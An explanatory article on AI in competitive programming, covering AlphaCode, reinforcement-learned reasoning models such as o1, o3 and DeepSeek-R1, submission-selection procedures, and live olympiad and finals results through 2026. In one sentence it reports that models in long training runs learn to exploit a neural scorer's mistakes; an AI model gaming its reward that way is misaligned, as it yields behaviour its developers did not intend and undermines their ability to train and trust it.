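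General pre-training was not enough by itself. According to Leblond, Gemini could not solve problem 1810G until the team fine-tuned it on contest problems for some time. Even then, AlphaCode 2 needed a lot of trial and error, and Google DeepMind considered it too expensive to run at scale. The company expected the next improvement to come from a stronger base model, Gemini Ultra.

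## How did reasoning models do without hand-built search?

While DeepMind was building systems for contests, general-purpose language models were still very bad at them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported Codeforces ratings of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, both below the 5th percentile of contestants. Yet GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for either test.

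GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems on LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. It could write short programs well enough, so it probably struggled more with finding a method than with writing the code.

GPT-4o, a later general-purpose model, reached a Codeforces rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of competitors. OpenAI used a different rating method in 2023, so the rise from 392 to 808 is only a rough measure of progress. GPT-4o was still far below the 1238 that AlphaCode reached in 2022 with a very large number of samples.

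The large jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with a rating of 1673. By the rating formula, o1 would finish ahead of GPT-4o in more than 99% of contests.

### Learning from answers a machine can check

OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning but published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in much more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only been pre-trained and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If an answer was a program, a server compiled it and ran it on a set of tests.

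The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from its final answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to score the reasoning, because in long training runs models learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

The training method, called GRPO, compares the 16 answers to the same problem. If answer i has reward r_i, its "advantage" is

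A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct and the format reward is the same for all. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct program has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one program is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

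Training makes answers longer even though this reward doesn't favour length, because an answer that includes a check, or a second approach after the first has failed, is more likely to be correct. During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from short answers to chains of thought with thousands of tokens, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when going back over its work. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

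R1-Zero learned without human examples of reasoning and reached a Codeforces rating of 1444. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training. R1 reached a rating of 2029, which put it in the 96.3rd percentile of Codeforces users.

In the same month, another Chinese team reported a similar result in *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Their model, also trained with rewards for passing tests, reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces. They did not use three more complicated tools that many researchers had expected to need: tree search, which explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones; value functions, which estimate how promising a partial solution is; and models that grade each step of the reasoning. A long chain of thought can partly replace these tools, because the model can try an approach, find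 that it fails and go back.

These two models are good evidence that the method works outside OpenAI, though the evidence from at least DeepSeek's model is not completely independent. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages in their pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which they had not included deliberately.

### How accuracy grows with length

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, measured how answer length affected results on contest problems alone. They trained a ByteDance model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 456 others from contests such as the IOI and ICPC. During training, the share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the average answer length, much as AlphaCode's solve rate had risen with the logarithm of the number of samples.

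The length limit affects what the model learns. At first, a correct answer earned the full reward if it had at most 90,000 tokens and nothing if it was longer. The researchers then tried a reward that falls linearly from 1 at 60,000 tokens to 0 at 90,000. With this change, the model solved more problems at the same average length.

Practice at finding mistakes also helped. Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues had the model judge whether each of 160,000 existing programs was correct. They rewarded it only for judging correctly, not for writing programs, but the share of problems it solved in one attempt still rose from about 20% to 26%. After the main training, the model solved about 38% with this preparation and 33% without it.

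Longer reasoning soon requires much more computation, because the computation a standard language model needs to process a text grows with the square of the text's length. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 GPUs.

### Three systems from OpenAI

OpenAI's February 2025 paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, compares reasoning that a model learns with search procedures that people design. It covers three systems. The first is o1, a general-purpose model. OpenAI then built the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 IOI by training o1 further on programming and adding a selection procedure like AlphaCode's. The third is o3, o1's successor, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning and has no selection procedure designed for contests.

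The table gives their ratings in simulated Codeforces contests, with GPT-4o for comparison. The percentiles are OpenAI's and refer to Codeforces competitors.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without its selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
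| o1-ioi, with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Further training on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and selection then added 407. The simplest selection step, discarding programs that fail the example tests, added 285 of those points, and clustering and reranking together then added only another 122. The filter's large gain is a little surprising, because OpenAI had trained o1 to run its own code and o1-ioi could do the same. Apparently o1-ioi still often finished with a program that failed an example.

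The gain from the full o1-ioi system to o3 was larger than the total gain from this selection. o3 was rated 510 points higher, so it would finish ahead of o1-ioi in about 95% of contests. OpenAI says that it trained o3 with much more computation than o1, but does not say what else changed. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from other improvements to the model.

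### How o1-ioi chose what to submit

The full procedure was an elaborate version of AlphaCode's. For the IOI, it worked like this:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate statement for each one. The model then wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and the system used them to make 256 inputs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the limits of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
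4. The system clustered the candidate programs by their outputs on these inputs, as AlphaCode did.
5. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and subtracted points for failing the example tests or producing errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it.
6. It went round the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once it had solved it, and could make 50 submissions per problem.

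The validators address a weakness of clustering. A correct program may do anything on an input that breaks the problem's rules, so invalid inputs can put correct programs into different clusters. The model also wrote the validators, and some were presumably wrong, which is a reason not to require them all to agree.

The penalty in step 5 serves a similar purpose to AlphaCode's rule of submitting one program per cluster. If a program fails, the others in its cluster probably contain the same mistake, so the penalty makes the system more likely to try another cluster. OpenAI chose the size of the penalties by testing random values in simulated contests with problems from earlier olympiads.

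The system could also use a solved subtask to eliminate programs for a harder one. If a program has earned full marks on a version of "Backspace" limited to 20 letters, its answers on short strings are almost certainly right. The system can then discard any candidate for the full problem that gives different answers on those strings, without using a submission.

### The 2024 olympiad

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants, just short of the top half who receive medals.

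Fifty submissions picked at random from the same programs would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. With only 50 submissions, the system had therefore missed programs worth another 149 points.

Most of this higher score was partial credit, as the programs OpenAI published show. Only "Nile" earned all 100 points, so it is the only one of the six problems that would have counted as solved under ICPC rules, which give no partial credit. "Message" earned 79.64, "Sphinx" 71.5, "Hieroglyphs" 44, "Mosaic" 42 and "Tree" 30, with the points for "Tree" coming from two programs that earned 17 and 13 on different subtasks. The six scores add up to 367.14, five more than the official total, probably because both programs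 for "Mosaic" solved the first subtask and the paper counted it twice.

Hugging Face's *Open R1*, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek's work, repeated part of the experiment by testing more than 40 reasoning models on the same olympiad. Each model wrote 50 programs per subtask, and a selection procedure similar to OpenAI's chose among them. No model won a bronze medal, though the general-purpose o1 came very close. o1-ioi had also narrowly missed bronze, with 200 times as many samples and extra training on programming. The two tests were not identical, but they suggest that OpenAI's specialised training and large-scale sampling helped only a little at the olympiad.

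OpenAI then ran o3 on the same six problems. It scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem, well above the gold threshold. That was 183 points more than o1-ioi under the same limit. The model received the original statement of each problem instead of a separate one for each subtask. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most test-time compute.

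This was a simulated contest, and OpenAI used a later version of o3 than in its Codeforces tests, with newer training data. The olympiad took place after the cutoff for that data, and a search of the training data found none of the olympiad problems.

Tossaporn Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 IOI and later coached contestants, thinks o3 improved more by becoming reliable with methods o1 already had than by learning new ones. In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja says that o1-ioi needed 10,000 attempts to find solutions that were "very deep" inside the model, and that reinforcement learning brought them to the surface.

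Experiments on ByteDance's model suggest that reinforcement learning does more than make known solutions more frequent. If that were its only effect, a model without it should catch up when given enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave their models 256 attempts per problem. The model before reinforcement learning solved between 57% and 59% of the problems at least once, while the fully trained one solved 73%. The gap might still close with 10,000 attempts, and other researchers have found no such gap in mathematics.

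### How o3 checks its own programs

OpenAI attributes o3's success mainly to the model learning to do for itself much of what an external procedure had done for o1-ioi. When a program is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares their outputs on small inputs.

For "Backspace", the slow program would try every combination of typing and pressing Backspace. This is easy for six letters, and such a simple program is hard to get wrong. If the two programs disagree on any short string, the fast one has a mistake, and o3 can use that string to find it.

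The paper prints one of these checks, a short test that o3 wrote for a problem about strings. The test made random strings of one to four letters, using only "a" and "b", and ran both programs on each string with several settings. It found no mismatches in about 30 comparisons.

Human contestants call this stress testing. In a comment on Codeforces user yummy's post about the IOI result, one contestant had asked whether OpenAI's 2024 system did it, and whether it might make the 10,000 submissions unnecessary. The reply pointed to the selection procedure instead. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3's habit of stress testing emerged from reinforcement learning and that OpenAI did not program it in. Reinforcement learning would favor the habit because a program that passes such a test is more likely to earn the reward.

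Unlike clustering, stress testing can find a mistake even if nearly all of o3's samples would have made it, because a slow program gives o3 something close to the right answers to compare against.

Comparing the two programs cannot catch every error. If o3 misread "Backspace" as simply skipping a letter, both programs would make that mistake and agree on the wrong answers. The example tests would catch this error, though not every misreading. Tests on four-letter strings also don't show whether the fast program is fast enough.

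### Did o3 need search?

OpenAI concluded that o3's own checks had removed the need for "hand-engineered clustering and selection pipelines". For its Codeforces rating, however, o3 still wrote 1,162 programs per problem, according to the appendix to OpenAI's paper. A learned scoring function ranked them, and o3 could submit up to ten.

The effect is clearest on problems that o3 rarely solved. On problem 1916E, rated 2300 for difficulty, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so submitting ten at random would solve the problem about 5% of the time. With ranking, o3 solved it on the first submission. The scoring function had ranked a correct program first, which would happen by luck about once in 194 tries.

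The paper gives the same figures for all 102 problems in its 12 test contests. Adding them up shows how much the ranking contributed overall.

| Programs submitted | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | about 46 |
| Ten, chosen at random | about 62 |
| Up to ten, in order of rank | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

Ranking submissions added about 11 solved problems, or nearly one per contest. The scoring function's first choice was correct on 62 problems, so one ranked submission did as well as ten random ones.

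The scoring function was far from perfect. On problem 2002F2, seven of o3's programs were correct, one more than on 1916E, but none was among the ten submitted. On 2002F1, o3 succeeded only after eight failed submissions. Still, ranking did better than random selection. On 13 problems, o3 wrote at least one correct program, but ten random submissions would have had at most an 11% chance of including one. Ranking solved seven of these problems, while random selection would have solved about one.

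On the other 23 unsolved problems, none of the 1,162 programs was correct, so no ranking could have helped.

OpenAI gives no rating for o3 without the ranking. It would certainly be lower than 2724, because most of the problems o3 solved only with the ranking were hard, and hard problems count for a lot near the top of the standings. The number of samples understates the size of the search, because each o3 sample includes a long chain of thought, while an AlphaCode sample was just a program. If o3 wrote about 60,000 tokens per sample, as ByteDance's model did, 1,162 samples would come to about 70 million tokens per problem.

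In September 2024, a contestant commenting on a post by the Codeforces user sberens predicted that this approach would not reach grandmaster level, a rating of 2400. The commenter described it as generating 1,000 solutions and narrowing them down to ten, and argued that hard problems need many steps of reasoning, so the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps. Five months later, OpenAI reported a rating of 2724 for a system that used nearly the same approach.

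The commenter's argument is sound, but it depends on how reliable each step is. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one sample in 1,000 will be correct. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, about one in three will be. Reinforcement learning can make each step more reliable and train the model to detect wrong steps, in which case a thousand samples are more than enough.

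### Which parts of the recipe went

The table compares what OpenAI did for o1-ioi at the olympiad with its two tests of o3.

| Part of the procedure | o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | o3, Codeforces | o3, IOI 2024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate statement for each subtask | Yes | No subtasks | No |
| Samples | 10,000 per subtask | 1,162 per problem | 1,024 per problem |
| Clustering on generated inputs | Yes | No | No |
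| Choice of submissions | Learned scores, with penalties tuned on past olympiads | Learned scores | The 50 samples with the most test-time compute |
| Slow program as a check | Not part of the procedure | Often written by o3 itself | Often written by o3 itself |

Reasoning models did without the parts that people had designed for programming contests, but still relied on sampling many programs and choosing among them. The learned scoring function is not specific to programming, since OpenAI had also used one with o1 in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample, 83% by majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

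The rule for choosing o3's olympiad submissions is even simpler, and OpenAI does not explain why it works. Perhaps o3's chains of thought are longest when it attempts the whole problem and checks its answer, instead of solving only an easy subtask. OpenAI does not report what 50 random samples from o3 would have scored, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

Search still adds a lot to a model that has already learned to reason. Zhang and colleagues had their model write a program, judge it, and use the criticism to write a better one, for up to 16 rounds. They ran 16 of these chains in parallel and submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts. The model solved 61% of problems this way, up from 34% with a single answer, and used 7.6 million tokens per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, solved 46%.

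With about 160,000 tokens per problem, one chain of revisions solved 49% of the problems, while separate attempts solved 45%. Choosing between finished programs was still the weak point. In a test with eight separate attempts and no revision, an earlier version of the model wrote at least one correct program for 54% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 48%, even after judging each program eight times.

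## How have AI systems done in live olympiads and finals?

Most of the ratings so far come from simulated contests, and the argument over AlphaCode 2 showed their weaknesses. In a live contest, the organisers choose problems that the contestants have not seen before. In an early live test, OpenAI's entry at the 2024 IOI just missed a bronze medal. From July 2025, AI systems entered several of the world's hardest contests, and a year later OpenAI beat every human finalist in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals.

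### Exact and optimisation problems

The 2025 AtCoder finals tested AI only in the heuristic division, whose problems differ in kind from those at the IOI or on Codeforces.

An exact problem has a right answer that a program must find. One example is finding the shortest route between two towns. Known algorithms do this quickly even on a map with 100,000 towns, so the judge can reject any program that gives a longer route.

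Suppose a van has to visit 100 towns and return to where it started. The number of possible orders has more than 150 digits, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest trip. The organisers therefore set this as an optimisation problem, where a trip doesn't have to be the shortest but shorter trips score better.

A common approach is to write a program that starts with any valid trip, makes small changes such as reversing part of it, and keeps the changes that help. Contestants spend much of their time deciding which changes to try, making the program fast enough to try millions of them, and adjusting its settings. But a new idea about the structure of the problem can help more than all this tuning.

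AtCoder's regular heuristic contests attract about 1,000 programmers and last from four hours to two weeks. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered an agent in one live in May 2025, with AtCoder's permission. The company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 human contestants.

### AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025

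Two months later, OpenAI's system faced 12 invited programmers in Tokyo. Under the rules on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) page, contestants had ten hours for one problem and could submit as often as every five minutes. AtCoder based the final ranking on each contestant's last submission, which it ran on new hidden tests, so contestants could not submit many versions and keep whichever happened to do best.

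Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as "Psyho" and used to work at OpenAI, won the contest. OpenAI's system came second after leading for most of the ten hours, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The final margin was 9.5%, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions.

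OpenAI published little about the system. Understanding AI describes it as an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning, while heise online calls it "specially adapted", so it is unclear how much OpenAI had prepared it for this kind of contest. It worked without human help for all ten hours. OpenAI sponsored the event, and AtCoder held the match as an exhibition alongside the final.

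AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata thought the AI was very good at raw optimisation but still weaker than people at creative heuristics. This fits the contest format, in which an AI system can revise a program, run it and measure the result repeatedly for ten hours without getting tired. That helps most when many small improvements add up, and less when a good score depends on an unusual idea. Since the final has only one problem, the organisers' choice of problem can decide the match.

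### The 2025 olympiad

At the IOI in Bolivia, which began later the same month, OpenAI scored 533.29 points out of 600. This was 95 points above the gold threshold, and only five of the 330 contestants did better. The appendix to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* compares OpenAI's scores with those of the winner, Hengxi Liu.

| Problem | OpenAI | Hengxi Liu |
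|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 100 |
| World Map | 93 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 |
| Migrations | 65 | 91.23 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 |

More than half of the points OpenAI lost were on "Migrations", the only problem on which Liu lost any. Under ICPC rules, which give no partial credit, OpenAI would have solved three problems and Liu five.

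The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reported that OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models this time, none of them trained for the olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to choose which of their programs to submit. The strongest model had recently reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged for programming. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by the following year the model alone might do better than any selection procedure the team could build around it.

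The programs had to pass the olympiad's own tests, but nobody supervised how OpenAI produced them. According to the IOI's committee minutes (2025), staff could check that companies competing onsite had no internet access, while those competing online, as OpenAI did, were "verified only by the honour system". Online companies had to follow the contestants' limits on time and submissions, and to state publicly that nobody had verified or supervised their entry. The Decoder's report of OpenAI's result mentions the limits but not the lack of verification or supervision.

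There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI helped the system, and a weaker model later reached a gold-medal score on the same problems. NVIDIA's researchers ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with an automatic selection procedure and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and it scored 446.75. Although this contest was simulated, the result makes it easy to believe that OpenAI's stronger system reached a gold-medal score without human help. It is weaker evidence that the system earned its other 87 points that way.

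The arrangement angered many national delegations, who had heard about it late. According to the IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), one company competed onsite and four online. OpenAI was one of the olympiad's new sponsors. Delegates asked how much the AI companies were paying, but the organisers would not give figures. The committee had made the companies wait a week before announcing results, so that they would not draw attention away from the students.

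In an informal vote, delegates still backed the idea of AI contests by 32 to one, with a strong push for onsite entries only. The olympiad's scientific committee also recommended accepting only onsite results in future, to rule out human help and leaked problems.

By February 2026, the IOI's committee had formed a working group to plan an AI contest but had not agreed to hold one at that year's olympiad (*Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, 2026). NVIDIA's run on the 2026 problems, held during the olympiad in August, outscored every human contestant. Ficek and colleagues report that it had the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the contestants.

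### The ICPC World Finals of 2025

In September 2025, 139 university teams competed in the ICPC World Finals in Baku. The top team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

Google's system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how several copies of Gemini worked on each problem. Each copy proposed a solution, ran programs and tests, and improved its solution using what all the copies had tried. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours.

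With a total time of 677 minutes, Gemini would have placed second among the university teams. St. Petersburg would have ranked above it because it solved one more problem, and time only breaks ties. SQ Magazine (2025) wrongly placed Gemini above St. Petersburg.

OpenAI's system received the same problem PDF and the same five hours as the teams. It combined GPT-5, which was already publicly available, with an experimental reasoning model. Both models wrote programs, and the experimental one chose which to submit. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025). The models could run their own code but had no internet access.

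GPT-5 wrote the programs for 11 problems, and each was correct on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to a human team's penalty time, but they could not have affected first place because no other entrant solved all 12 problems.

Much of this result therefore came from a model that anyone could use. But GPT-5 might not have solved 11 problems by itself, because another model chose which of its programs to submit. OpenAI did not report what GPT-5 would have submitted on its own.

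An official ICPC judge marked OpenAI's programs during the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but Lin and Cheng note that it did not check Google's system or how the system produced them.

### How Gemini solved Problem C

Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour. No university team solved it, though St. Petersburg solved the other 11 problems.

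The problem describes a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program must find the setting that fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. The program cannot try every setting because there are infinitely many.

A small example shows how Gemini's method works. Suppose a pump delivers 12 litres a minute to two reservoirs of equal size, A and B. It can send liquid through a left duct, which carries everything to A, or a right duct, which carries a third to A and two-thirds to B. Both reservoirs are full only when the slower one fills, so the aim is to make the smaller of the flows into A and B as large as possible.

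Gemini's method gives each reservoir a weight, or priority value. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted total of the flows is their weighted average. For any fixed weights, the setting with the largest weighted total is easy to find, because each junction can send all its liquid in the more valuable direction. In a large network, the program can calculate the value of each direction by dynamic programming, working back from the reservoirs to the source.

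| Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of using the left duct | Value of using the right duct | Largest weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, connects these totals to the original problem:

largest possible value of the smallest flow = smallest value, over all weights, of the largest weighted total

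An average is never less than the smallest number in it, so each row of the table gives an upper limit on the smaller flow. By the theorem, some setting reaches the lowest of these limits. Here that limit is 6 litres a minute, and the pump reaches it by sending a quarter of the liquid left and three-quarters right. A then receives 3 from each duct, and B receives 6 from the right one.

The program still has to find the best weights. The largest weighted total is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights, so ternary search can find its minimum. The search calculates the total at two points and discards the part of the range beyond the point with the higher value. If the points divide the range into thirds, 50 rounds reduce it to less than two billionths of its original width. With three reservoirs, the program has two weights to choose and can nest one ternary search inside another.

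These tools are all well known. The hard step was seeing that a question about infinitely many duct settings could be turned into a search for a few weights.

### The Meta Hacker Cup

Meta's Hacker Cup had a separate track for AI systems. Korotkevich won the human contest with 71 points, and a single researcher, known online as phpduke, won the AI track with 70.

With this result, someone without a large company's resources came very close to the best human performance. But one person can build a system around a model that a large company has trained, so the result is not evidence that training such a model has become cheap. The comparison with Korotkevich is also inexact, because he and the system competed in separate tracks.

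### AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in July 2026 and entered both divisions. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in the algorithm division a year earlier.

OpenAI won by so much that Dębiak said it had "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour humans, so a lucky choice of problem is unlikely to explain the win.

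The contest lasted two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 but do not mention work on the program during those hours. If OpenAI's system could keep working, it had ten more hours while its opponents needed to sleep. That is still much less than the extra days Dębiak thought humans would need.

The algorithm final took place the next day, with seven hours for five problems. Dębiak said AtCoder's onsite problems take a great deal of thought but are relatively easy to program. The points below are from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), and the results are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

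| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | The 12 human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved in under an hour | Solved by at least one |
| B | 900 | Solved in under an hour | Solved by at least one |
| C | 1,500 | Solved in under an hour | Solved by none |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved by at least one |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Solved by none |

OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 points. The best human contestant scored 4,300, which must have come from problems A, B and D, since no other combination adds up to that score. The system therefore took far longer on a problem that a human solved than on C, which no human solved.

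Problems D and E were unusually hard even for AtCoder. After two hours, OpenAI's system had failed several attempts at them. Dębiak noted that AI was past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless. Extra time helps a system much more if it can still succeed after two hours of failed attempts.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system was a model with a small program around it to increase test-time compute. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and had no internet access. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

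AtCoder had offered a bonus of 600,000 yen, on top of the million-yen first prize, to any finalist who won the contest and beat the AI. At the award ceremony, the organisers instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

### What do "the same conditions" include?

Companies often say that their systems competed under the same conditions as people. This usually means the same problems, time limit and submission limits, and often no internet access. These limits matter, but they affect people and computers differently.

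The three members of an ICPC team can put in at most 15 person-hours during the five-hour contest, and only one can type at a time. An AI system can work on all 12 problems at once and make many attempts at each. A thousand copies of a model can do 5,000 hours of work in the same five hours.

Parallel attempts also make a submission limit less restrictive. In NVIDIA's experiment with gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 olympiad, the system scored 332.27 points when it had 50 programs per subtask to choose from and 446.75 when it had 5,000. Both runs stayed within the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Under the medal thresholds published by the IOI (2025), the smaller run would have earned bronze and the larger one gold.

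The larger run needed about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and another 7.3 billion to rank them. OpenAI has not said how much computation its own olympiad entry used.

A ban on internet access also affects people and models differently. Neither can look up a solution during the contest, but the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code, which may include thousands of old problems and their solutions. People also practise on old problems, but on far fewer.

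Energy use is harder to compare because companies rarely publish the figures. One exception is *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a mathematics paper that describes NVIDIA's official entry at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The entry scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. The full run used 4,800 GPU-hours and produced about 2.31 billion tokens, which would take about 13 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

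If each of those GPUs used about a kilowatt, the run took 4,800 kilowatt-hours. A person uses about 100 watts, or 0.9 kilowatt-hours over the nine hours of the olympiad, so the AI system would have used roughly 5,000 times as much energy as one contestant. More than two-thirds of its computation was unnecessary in hindsight, because it had found all six of the proofs it submitted after 1,464 GPU-hours. Programming contests may need more or less computation.

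Whether these differences make a contest unfair depends on what the result is supposed to show. The results are poor evidence that AI solves problems more efficiently than people, since the amount of computation used is mostly undisclosed and probably very large. They are much better evidence that AI can solve problems the best human contestants can't solve in the time allowed. More people working in parallel might not have solved them either. None of the 139 teams in Baku, which had 417 members in total, solved Problem C in five hours.

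Time limits also favour AI. If Dębiak's guess about the 2026 heuristic final is right, people could have reached OpenAI's score with more time. They might also have solved the algorithm problems that defeated every finalist.

The table lists the live results in order. In most cases the organisers confirmed the score, while the account of how the system worked comes from the company that built it.

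| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Heuristic, July 2025 | OpenAI internal model | Second | First, by 9.5% (Dębiak) | Exhibition match held by AtCoder |
| IOI, July–August 2025 | OpenAI, several general-purpose models | 533.29 out of 600 | 591.23 (Liu) | Online entry, honour system |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 and an experimental model | 12 of 12 problems | 11 (St. Petersburg) | Official judge marked the programs |
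| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 (St. Petersburg) | Remote entry; ICPC confirmed the solutions, not the system |
| Meta Hacker Cup | phpduke's system | 70 points | 71 (Korotkevich) | Separate AI track |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Heuristic, July 2026 | OpenAI system | First, by a wide margin | Second | Exhibition match held by AtCoder |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Algorithm, July 2026 | OpenAI model comparable to GPT-5.6 | 8,300 out of 8,300 | 4,300 | Exhibition match held by AtCoder |
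| IOI, August 2026 | NVIDIA system | 535.4 out of 600 | 498.27 | Unofficial run during the contest |

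## How high are current Codeforces ratings, and how far can they be trusted?

Live contests take place only a few times a year, so companies often report a Codeforces rating when they release a new model. They calculate these ratings themselves by replaying past rounds, so no model's rating comes from competing in live rounds, as a person's does.

### Ratings since o3

In February 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* estimated that o3's rating of 2724 would put it among the 200 best active Codeforces users. The very best of these users solved more than 85% of the problems in the test contests they had entered, while o3 solved 73 of 102 (72%).

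A year later, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a rating of 3455 for an upgraded version of Deep Think, the company's specialised reasoning mode. Only seven active users had higher ratings at the time. The later figures in the table come from two DeepSeek papers, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Published | Model | Rating | Place among active users |
|---|---|---|---|
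| February 2025 | o3 | 2724 | Top 200 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 8th |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | 23rd |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4, as listed by DeepSeek | 3168 | – |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, as listed by DeepSeek | 3052 | – |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3471 | Probably top ten |

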